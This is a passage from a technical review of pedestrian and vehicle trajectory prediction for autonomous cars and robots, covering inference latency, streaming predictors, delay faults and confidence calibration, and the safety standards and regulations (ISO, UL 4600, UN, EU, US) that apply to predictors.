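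The map improved predictions more than the label for distracted pedestrians did. On STCrowd, adding the map cut the error from 0.32 to 0.28 metres and the share of predicted paths that ran into obstacles from 1.8% to 1.1%. Adding the label reduced the error by another centimetre, or two centimetres for distracted people. Long and colleagues added these labels themselves, but a robot in a crowd would have to recognise distracted people from its own camera.

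## What a late prediction costs: inference latency

An accurate, well-calibrated forecast can still arrive too late. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out at that distance, the car can just stop in time if it brakes immediately. If the software needs another 100 milliseconds to produce its forecast, the car covers 1.5 metres before braking, which leaves 17.25 metres, and it reaches the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 17.25) = 4.2 m/s, or about 15 km/h.

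| Extra delay | Distance covered before braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.15 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 25 ms | 0.4 m | 2.1 m/s |
| 50 ms | 0.75 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 100 ms | 1.5 m | 4.2 m/s |
| 200 ms | 3.0 m | 6.0 m/s |
| 500 ms | 7.5 m | 9.5 m/s |

The impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so cutting the delay to a quarter only halves the impact speed. These figures describe the borderline case, in which the car would only just have stopped in time without the delay. If the pedestrian were five metres further away, the car could brake a third of a second late and still stop in time.

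### Model latency, reaction time and update rate

Latency is the time between an observation and the output computed from it. Researchers who build predictors usually measure only model latency, the duration of the forward pass that turns prepared input into predicted paths. Whether a car stops in time for a pedestrian depends on the reaction time of the whole system, from the pedestrian's first step until the brakes take hold.

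Suppose the car waits up to 100 milliseconds for the next sensor reading, then spends 80 on detection and tracking, 35 on prediction, 50 on planning and 150 on building up brake force. The total is up to 415 milliseconds, in which the car travels 6.2 metres. Prediction accounts for about half a metre of that, and a predictor twice as fast would save about 26 centimetres. Intentional delays also add to the distance. Uber's Tempe software waited one second before braking, which is longer than almost every model latency in this section.

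The update rate is how often a new forecast appears. A system with a high update rate can still have a long latency, because its stages can work on different sensor readings at the same time. For example, a system that takes 300 milliseconds from start to finish can deliver a forecast every 100 milliseconds.

If the software instead finishes processing one reading before it starts on the next, a result is already one latency old when it appears. It remains the newest result until the next one is ready, so its age can reach twice the model latency, as *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. If a pedestrian moves just after a reading, the software likewise cannot respond until two cycles have passed.

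### What an average hides

Zong and colleagues report the average latency of nine predictors on an RTX A5000 graphics card, each handling one agent at a time. The averages range from 10 milliseconds for AutoBot to 65 for MTR. Their own predictor averages 37 milliseconds, and they conclude that it meets a real-time limit of 100 milliseconds. If that limit has to cover every step from sensing to control, MTR would leave only 35 milliseconds for the other steps.

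An average is also a poor guide to the slowest forecasts, which tend to come in crowded scenes. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) timed a predictor called RealMotion at 44 milliseconds for 16 agents and 273 for 128. If a car met 16 agents for 90% of a trip and 128 for the rest, the average would be 0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 273 = 67 milliseconds. That is below 100, but with 128 agents around it, a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 4.1 metres before a forecast was ready.

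A car that makes ten forecasts per second makes 36,000 an hour. A delay that affects one forecast in 10,000 would occur about 3.6 times an hour but hardly change the average latency. To assess safety, an engineer needs the worst-case latency, or at least a very high percentile, measured in the busiest scenes the car will enter.

The planner also needs a deadline for each forecast, because no test can prove that a slower case will never occur. If the forecast misses the deadline, the planner can keep using the previous one or switch to a constant-velocity prediction.

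### Carrying work over from the last forecast

Most benchmark predictors process each moment separately. They take in several seconds of past movement, encode the whole scene, output their forecasts and discard everything. At the next moment they start again, although almost nothing in the scene has changed. A streaming predictor instead keeps the encoded scene and updates it.

Two streaming predictors from Graz University of Technology use this approach. Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026), in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling*, introduced SEAM, and SHARP extends the same idea. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, each SHARP update works as follows:

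1. The network encodes only the newest second of movement and the nearby lanes. Each agent and each section of lane becomes a list of 128 numbers.
2. An attention layer combines these lists with those from the previous update. A learned bonus strengthens the link between an agent's new list and its old one, so information about earlier movement survives without being read again.
3. The network takes the six endpoints it predicted last time, collects the agents and lanes within 30 metres of each, and encodes these groups separately.
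4. The decoder reads both sets of information and produces six new paths with probabilities. The old paths then help to refine the new ones.

Suppose the previous forecast predicted that a car would turn into a side street, where a pedestrian is now approaching a crossing. The pedestrian may be 50 metres from the car but is close to a predicted endpoint, so the third step makes the network process information about them. Predictors such as QCNet and SmartRefine get similar information by drafting a path, examining the scene along it and revising the path within one forecast. SEAM and SHARP use the last forecast as the draft, which avoids the extra rounds.

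SEAM's speed comes largely from decoding once. The carried-over information mainly improves accuracy. The same network had an error score of 2.00 without this information, even with all five seconds of history in one pass, and 1.85 with it.

### Speed and accuracy compared

The table gives the model latency on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The error score is the final displacement error, in metres, of the closest of six predicted paths, plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the predictor assigned to that path.

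| Predictor | 1 agent | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents | 128 agents | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 141 ms | 303 ms | 565 ms | 1,092 ms | Out of memory | 1.91 |
| RealMotion | 19 ms | 44 ms | 79 ms | 140 ms | 273 ms | 1.89 |
| DeMo | 25 ms | 35 ms | 49 ms | 88 ms | 180 ms | 1.84 |
| SHARP | 21 ms | 33 ms | 35 ms | 57 ms | 105 ms | 1.83 |

RealMotion is the fastest with one agent. With 64 agents, a car at 15 m/s would travel 0.9 metres while SHARP computes its predictions and 16 metres while QCNet does. RealMotion and DeMo are also streaming predictors, so SHARP's lead over them must come from other design choices, such as shorter input windows and a lighter decoder.

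The comparison probably exaggerates QCNet's disadvantage. Each batch contained separate recorded scenes with one predicted agent each, whereas a car predicts many agents in a single scene. QCNet describes agents and lanes relative to one another, which lets agents in the same scene share much of the encoding. It can also reuse stored results from past observations, but Prutsch and colleagues timed it as a snapshot method.

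The accuracy differences are small. A predictor that gave all six paths equal probability would have a penalty of (5/6)² = 0.69. SHARP's average penalty is 0.64 and DeMo's is 0.67, so neither is much better than such a predictor at picking out the closest path. On distance alone, DeMo's final error is two centimetres lower than SHARP's.

Speed also depends on the graphics card. These are the model latencies for 32 agents:

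| Predictor | V100 | A10 | RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 680 ms | Not given | 565 ms |
| RealMotion | 88 ms | 85 ms | 79 ms |
| DeMo | 83 ms | 71 ms | 49 ms |
| SEAM | 50 ms | 39 ms | Not given |
| SHARP | Not given | Not given | 35 ms |

DeMo takes 69% longer on the V100 than on the RTX 3090, while RealMotion takes only 11% longer. A speed ranking from one GPU may therefore not hold on the computer in a car. Both papers timed only the forward pass, leaving out data loading and preparation so that differences between programs would not distort the comparison. None of the timings in this section covers the full delay from sensor to brakes on a real vehicle.

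### What streaming costs

The software has no movement history for a pedestrian who has just come out from behind a van. RealMotion and DeMo read three seconds of movement, so the software must wait for that history to accumulate or forecast from less history than the network was trained on. With only one second of history, DeMo's minADE on Argoverse 2 rose from 0.61 to 0.99 metres, and SHARP's rose from 0.64 to 0.76. SHARP's error rises less because its training also rewards accurate forecasts from each one-second window alone. Without that training, its error with one second of history was 1.11 metres.

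A stream can also run longer than those the network was trained on. RealMotion and DeMo train on exactly three updates, but a car may follow the same vehicle for minutes. After eight seconds of observation, DeMo's minADE over the next three seconds was 0.41 metres, compared with 0.28 for SHARP.

Errors can also carry over from one update to the next. Prutsch and colleagues tested this by moving the old endpoints by up to five metres in each direction, which raised SHARP's final error only from 1.19 to 1.23 metres. Removing 80% of the links between agents' old and new lists, as if the tracker had lost their identities, raised it to 1.22 metres. The network evidently recovers most of the information from the agents' positions. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's predictor lost the object's whole history when its class changed.

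On Argoverse 2, both SEAM and SHARP advance one second per update. A car that refreshes its forecasts every tenth of a second, as Zoox's does, would need either overlapping windows or ten stored scenes used in rotation. The published accuracy figures cover neither arrangement.

### Sharing the scene and shrinking the network

Many predictors encode the scene separately from the viewpoint of each agent they predict. For eight cars at one junction, a predictor such as Wayformer would encode the 512 nearest map lines for each car, or 4,096 lines in total, although most of them are the same. Encoding the scene once for all agents avoids this repetition but makes learning less efficient, according to *SceneMotion* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2024). A recording with eight agents supplies eight training examples if the network encodes it from each agent's viewpoint, but only one if it uses a common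 viewpoint. With a common viewpoint, the network must also learn to convert between that viewpoint and each agent's own.

As a compromise, SceneMotion gives each agent a smaller view with 128 map lines, compresses the views to a fixed size and combines them into one description of the scene, so eight agents require 1,024 encoded lines. Training took 33 hours, compared with 104 for HPTR, which uses 512 lines. On the Waymo data, SceneMotion's minADE was about one centimetre higher than HPTR's, but its score on the dataset's main measure was slightly better.

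Running several networks as an ensemble slows prediction. An ensemble of eight copies of the MotionLM predictor scored 0.218 on the Waymo benchmark for joint forecasts, where higher is better, compared with 0.179 for SceneMotion. But Wagner and colleagues consider the ensemble too slow for real-time use. The delay also limits how useful ensembles are for recognising unfamiliar scenes.

A smaller network usually needs less computation, but parameter count is a poor guide to speed. SHARP has 4.6 million parameters and RealMotion has 2.9 million, yet SHARP is faster with 16 or more agents. A slower network does not necessarily predict better, either. When Zong and colleagues tested predictors in cities that were not in the training data, MTR was the slowest and had a minADE of 1.36 metres, while Wayformer took 14 milliseconds and had a minADE of 1.04 metres. Their own predictor reduced minADE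 to 0.90 metres but took 23 milliseconds longer than Wayformer.

### Forecasting to the moment of use

Software can also correct for the delay without shortening it. Peng and colleagues' system, LASP, does this for a detector that locates road users in camera images. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, LASP processes 1.8 images per second. A result is therefore about 0.56 seconds old when it appears and 1.1 seconds old when the next one replaces it. A cyclist riding at 4 m/s moves about 2.2 metres in the first of those times and 4.4 metres in the second.

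LASP outputs each object's position and a short predicted path. When the planner needs a position, the software reads the point on the path that matches the time elapsed since the image was taken, which takes almost no computation. Peng and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on the nuScenes dataset using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when more objects are detected close to their true positions.

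| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last result | 0.304 |
| Forecast one fixed moment ahead | 0.314 |
| Extend each object's velocity | 0.331 |
| Speed up the network to 3.4 images per second | 0.334 |
| LASP's predicted paths | 0.353 |

Extrapolating from velocity gives more than half of LASP's improvement and nearly matches the faster network. The experiment measured detection, so it does not show how much the same correction would improve a motion predictor's forecasts several seconds ahead.

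The correction lengthens reaction time. StreamPETR, the detector that LASP builds on, processes 2.1 images per second on the same computer, so LASP's additions delay each result by roughly 80 milliseconds. More fundamentally, no method of this kind can correct for an event that happens after the camera captures the image. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb just after that, LASP may need 1.1 seconds to register it. A car at 15 m/s covers 16.7 metres in that time, almost its entire stopping distance.

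This distinction weakens an argument for fast predictors made by Prutsch and colleagues. They note that a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, and conclude that reducing displacement error by a few centimetres has no practical benefit if the predictor is slower. But a motion forecast already contains the agent's expected position 50 milliseconds later. If the planner checks the forecast's timestamp and starts reading from that position, the delay shortens the usable horizon by 50 milliseconds and postpones the response to anything new, but it does not add 0.7 metres to the position error. Speed still matters because a later response lengthens the stopping distance.

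### Computing time in a driving test

The 2023 driving study by Tran and colleagues found that a predictor's computing time sometimes affected driving more than its accuracy did, but only when the simulator kept running while the predictor computed. If the simulator pauses for each forecast, the closed-loop score can therefore favour a slow predictor that would do badly on the road.

A more accurate predictor may also save time by detecting earlier that a pedestrian is about to cross. Suppose predictor A can detect the crossing from an image taken 200 milliseconds before the one predictor B needs. If A takes 300 milliseconds longer to compute, the car starts braking 100 milliseconds later than with B, which in the opening example means an impact at 4.2 m/s. If A takes only 50 milliseconds longer, the car starts braking 150 milliseconds sooner. Neither displacement error nor latency alone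 is enough to determine which predictor gives the car more time.

### Robots with small computers

Most mobile robots cannot carry a desktop graphics card. LASP runs at 24.3 images per second on an RTX 3090, more than 13 times its speed on the embedded Jetson AGX Orin. Based on the raw computing power Peng and colleagues report, the difference should be less than sevenfold, so specifications cannot replace a measurement. If SHARP slowed down as much as LASP, its 33 milliseconds for 16 agents would become about 0.45 seconds. The true figure could be quite different because the two networks do different work.

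A robot among pedestrians moves more slowly than a car. During a delay of 0.45 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels less than half a metre, but a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 0.6 metres. The gap between them shrinks by more than a metre, which is more than the safety margins in many of the crowd experiments described earlier.

*Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi, October 2026) describes a predictor small enough for such computers. It has 262,000 parameters, about one-eighteenth as many as SHARP. The predictor uses Mamba, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows more slowly with sequence length than a transformer's. It reads two seconds of a person's movement both forwards and backwards and predicts the next three seconds.

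Al-Tawil and colleagues ran the predictor on a TIAGo robot with a Jetson Orin and say it works in real time. They report neither a latency nor a measured frame rate, so nobody can compare its speed with that of other predictors. The robot also has to find each person's hips in the colour image, look up their distance in the depth image and smooth the result, and these steps may well take longer than running the small network.

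Smoothing adds a delay that measurements of computing time do not include. The last filter mixes each new position with the previous smoothed one. If the new position has a weight of 0.35, as the paper's settings suggest, the smoothed track of a person walking steadily lags by 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.9 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is 62 milliseconds, or nine centimetres at walking pace. The filter also makes a sudden stop look gradual, so the forecast would respond late even if computing it took no time.

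The small network predicts each person separately, so it cannot represent two people making room for each other. On ETH and UCY, it had an average displacement error of 0.29 metres, the lowest in the paper's comparison. The paper describes this as the error of a single predicted path, but its illustrations show the best of several samples. The result would be less impressive if the error was also measured that way.

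### Delay as a fault

The delays described so far come from computers working normally. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused delays in a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving racing car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. A Jetson Nano, a much weaker computer than the Orin, drove the car using camera images. In five runs, the researchers varied the processing time and repeatedly froze the camera image, so the car kept steering by an old view. An overloaded or overheated computer can cause the same fault.

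In the experiment, a neural network used the latest image to estimate the probability that the car would still be close to the centre line up to 50 steps later. It did not predict what other road users would do. Its AUROC for distinguishing safe from unsafe cases was 0.94 in normal driving and fell to 0.76 with the delays. A frozen image of a straight stretch can look safe while the car is already entering a bend.

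The network also became overconfident. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 26 percentage points during the delays. Mao and colleagues reduced it to 13 points by moving the probabilities closer to 50% when the situation looked unusual:

T = T₀ exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

adjusted probability = sigmoid(logit(p) / T)

The score ρ measures how unusual the images are, and δ does the same for the steering and the car's response to it. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the starting value T₀ come from earlier data, which included no frozen images or delayed steering. The logit converts a probability into a number between minus and plus infinity, and the sigmoid converts it back. With T = 2, a stated probability of 95% becomes 81%.

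ρ distinguished delayed from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.81, while δ, at 0.56, was little better than chance. Mao and colleagues had expected δ to do better, since each frozen image looks normal. They attribute the result to the delayed car steering too late and leaving its usual line, after which the camera sees unfamiliar views. The image score therefore detects the consequence of the delay, when the car may already be in trouble. Calculating both scores from scratch also takes about half a second, although the researchers propose updating them in the background. A timestamp on each image should reveal a late or frozen frame before the car goes off course, but the comparison does not include this check.

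## What safety standards and vehicle regulations ask of a predictor

Tests can measure a predictor's error, calibration, alarm rate and latency, but they do not settle how much evidence is enough to show that it is safe for a robotaxi service in a particular city. Voluntary industry standards describe how a company should argue that it is safe enough. Binding rules mostly concern the whole vehicle, and US federal rules do not require approval before the service starts.

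### Hazards without a fault

The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor. But a predictor can misjudge a pedestrian when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

Engineers who apply ISO 21448 look for weaknesses in a system and for the triggering conditions that turn each weakness into a hazard. When a Waymo car hit the towed pickup in Phoenix, the weakness was a wrong forecast for some towed vehicles, and the triggering condition was sharply turned wheels on the rearmost axle. The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Waymo's engineers presumably did not know about this hazardous scenario before the crash.

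To support the city claim, the operator would have to list local triggering conditions, test each one, and show that few unlisted hazards remain. The operator chooses its own target. If it accepts one dangerous forecast per million pedestrians encountered at the kerb, it needs about three million of these encounters with no dangerous forecast to be 95% confident of meeting the target. At 200 encounters an hour, that takes 15,000 hours of driving. If a new release changes the forecasts, some of this evidence may no longer apply.

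ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends vehicle safety standards to machine-learned components. Engineers derive requirements for the network from those for the vehicle, and set further requirements for the training and test data. Cyclists are rare in datasets such as Argoverse 2, so an operator in a city with many cyclists would need a separate requirement for predicting them and enough local recordings to test it. The specification does not prescribe a maximum displacement error or a method for explaining the network.

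### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, specifies what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to cover. It has separate clauses on prediction, machine learning and timing, so it addresses a predictor more directly than the binding rules do. It doesn't set pass/fail limits, so the company chooses and justifies its own, and an independent assessor checks the argument.

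One branch for the city claim could use the simple planner from the opening section, which keeps driving only if the probability that a pedestrian will cross is below 0.001.

| Part of the branch | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The predictor is safe enough for this city |
| Narrower claim | When the forecast probability of crossing is below 0.001, fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians cross |
| Argument | The planner drives on only in these cases, so they are where a wrong forecast is most dangerous |
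| Evidence | The predictor gave 3,000 different pedestrians in this city such a forecast, and none of them crossed |
| Possible objection | All the recordings date from summer |
| Evidence after launch | The operator keeps counting and investigates every crossing |

If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no crossing among 3,000 people would be 5%, so the evidence supports the narrower claim with 95% confidence. That evidence doesn't cover pedestrians the tracker missed or forecasts that arrived too late, which need their own branches of the argument. The claim is also about the predictor and planner together, because it depends on the planner's threshold, and the operator would have to count again with a different planner.

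### The new United Nations rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

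Neither Regulation 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation was binding on manufacturers in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. Each country decides separately whether to put the Global Technical Regulation into national law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States almost certainly will not.

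According to Sidley's analysis, the draft Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, write a safety case, monitor vehicles in service and record safety data. The driving system must not cause a collision and must respond to relevant objects and events. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and mandates no particular technology, so the city claim would appear in the manufacturer's own safety case, and a manufacturer whose system has no separate predictor could leave it out. The monitoring duty applies to the company, which must investigate and report events across its fleet. An onboard alarm for doubtful forecasts is separate from this duty, though it could supply evidence for it.

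The working group's co-chair confirmed that the rules rely more on these management duties than on strict tests and pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). In a later paper summarised on the site, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

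An older UN rule comes closer to limiting response time. Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead if

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC is the time to collision in seconds once the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, and v is the closing speed in m/s. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the remaining 0.35 seconds covers everything from sensing to the build-up of brake force. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car must avoid the collision if the TTC is above 1.18 seconds.

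The example system in the section on latency needed up to 0.415 seconds, so it could fail this test if it waited until the other vehicle was 30 centimetres into the lane. But the requirement applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A predictor that recognises the lane change during that time lets the car react sooner, so a manufacturer can comply with either a fast system or an early forecast.

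### European approval

The EU already has binding rules for driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers those operating in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in automated valet parking, so it could apply to a robotaxi service in one city. Such vehicles have so far depended on a scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. For valet parking, it caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with anyone crossing or cutting into its path.

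The 2022 regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, for example when a pedestrian is hidden from view or another vehicle may cut in. This requirement applies to the vehicle's driving. The regulation does not explicitly mention prediction, and its performance requirements set no limit on forecast error. Its definition of time to collision assumes constant speeds, much like a constant-velocity forecast.

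Manufacturers must give the approval authority an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram. The outline may include a box labelled "prediction", but it does not show why a network made a particular forecast.

The vehicle must diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. It must also recognise when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the weather, light, road types and other conditions the manufacturer designed it for. An ODD check does not test whether an input is out-of-distribution, since a pickup towed at an angle along a dry, sunny street can be within the ODD but unlike anything in the training data.

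An investigation like the one in Tempe would need more data than the rules require vehicles to record. They must store events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, with a reason, a position and a time accurate to within one second, but they do not have to store predicted paths. These records would not show that Uber's software changed its forecast for Herzberg several times in little more than a second.

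The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft of these rules for not systematically including wheelchair users and e-scooter riders in the assessment. A predictor may forecast these road users badly if its training data included few of them, and a test without them would not reveal the problem.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

A US operator needs no federal approval for its predictor or driving system. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and Sidley notes that no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving. NHTSA examined how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones, in *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). It also requires companies to report incidents involving automated driving, and it can investigate defects and order recalls.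 Federal checks on automated driving therefore happen mainly after the cars are on the road.

In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, testing methods and driving competence, but the comment period runs until July 2027.

States control access to their roads. California requires permits for testing and deployment and can restrict where a company drives, as it did with Waymo's freeway trips. In Texas, a company must declare before running a commercial driverless service that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails. Both states authorize the operation of vehicles rather than components such as the predictor. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

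### Why a warehouse robot can do without a forecast

ISO 3691-4 (2023), the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop before a rigid part hits them. The tests use stationary cylinders to represent a person, one lying across the path and a thinner one standing upright. ISO 13482, for personal care and service robots, also uses protective stops, along with limits on speed and contact force.

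A protective stop needs only a distance. To stop before a person walking straight towards it can reach it, a robot needs a gap of

S = h(t + r/a) + rt + r² / 2a

Here h is the person's speed, r the robot's speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration when braking. With h = 1.6 m/s, a common design value, r = 1 m/s, t = 0.2 seconds and a = 2 m/s², the gap is 1.12 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.57 metres. The robot stops whenever anyone comes closer than that, whatever the predictor forecasts. As long as the scanner and brakes work independently of the predictor, a bad forecast leads to a needless stop or detour rather than a collision at speed.

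A car can't use this rule in a city. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk four metres in that time. The car would have to brake for everyone within four metres of its path, an area that on many streets includes the whole pavement. It can keep moving only if it predicts that most of these people will stay where they are.

The rule is also impractical in a crowd. At one person per square metre, as in the university cafeteria, somebody is almost always within 1.57 metres, so the robot would hardly move. Slowing to 0.3 m/s reduces the required gap to 0.64 metres, which may still be too large. Stopping can also be dangerous for a robot that carries a person or has to balance. In these situations, a good forecast is again important for safety.

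### Testing the vehicle or inspecting its parts

AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, supports rules that set performance requirements rather than prescribe designs. Such rules cover what matters to other road users and apply equally to modular and end-to-end systems. The driving experiments described earlier support this view, because predictors with lower displacement errors often did not lead to better driving. A legal limit on minADE could therefore prohibit a safer car.

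A whole-vehicle test covers only the scenes someone thought to include, and developers can tune their software to a published list. A failed test also does not show which part caused the failure. Japan raised a similar concern about end-to-end systems in an October 2026 paper to the UN working group. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited insight into the systems' decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of a crash. Japan proposed considering special requirements for these systems, and the group put them on the agenda for its meeting of 7 to 11 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's draft amendments are due by January 2029.

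The United Kingdom is exploring whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then sell the same system to several manufacturers without repeating every assessment. The British paper also lists drawbacks: requirements are hard to divide between the companies, a supplier may withhold information, and legal responsibility may become unclear. Prediction adds a technical problem, because a predictor trained with one car's sensors may do worse with another's.

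The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, models and updates, using standards such as ISO 21448. This would save a lot of work by avoiding special tests for AI and new approvals for each model update. But an audit of procedures may not catch a specific bad update, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. A test that included a school bus and compared the cars' decisions before and after that update could have revealed the change.

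Regulators can also look for warning signs while vehicles are in use. In a study that the European Commission presented to the UN group, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Both indicators can be used with any vehicle design, but they don't show whether a wrong prediction caused the car to come too close.

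There is strong evidence against using displacement error as a pass mark, but forecasts are still worth inspecting. In Tempe, investigators used the recorded forecasts to trace the failure to specific software rules, which they could not have done with a crash test or a mileage figure. Regulators could require modular systems to store the paths and probabilities they predicted before a collision, without prescribing how to compute them. An end-to-end system that outputs no forecast would have nothing to store, so investigators would still face the problem Japan described.
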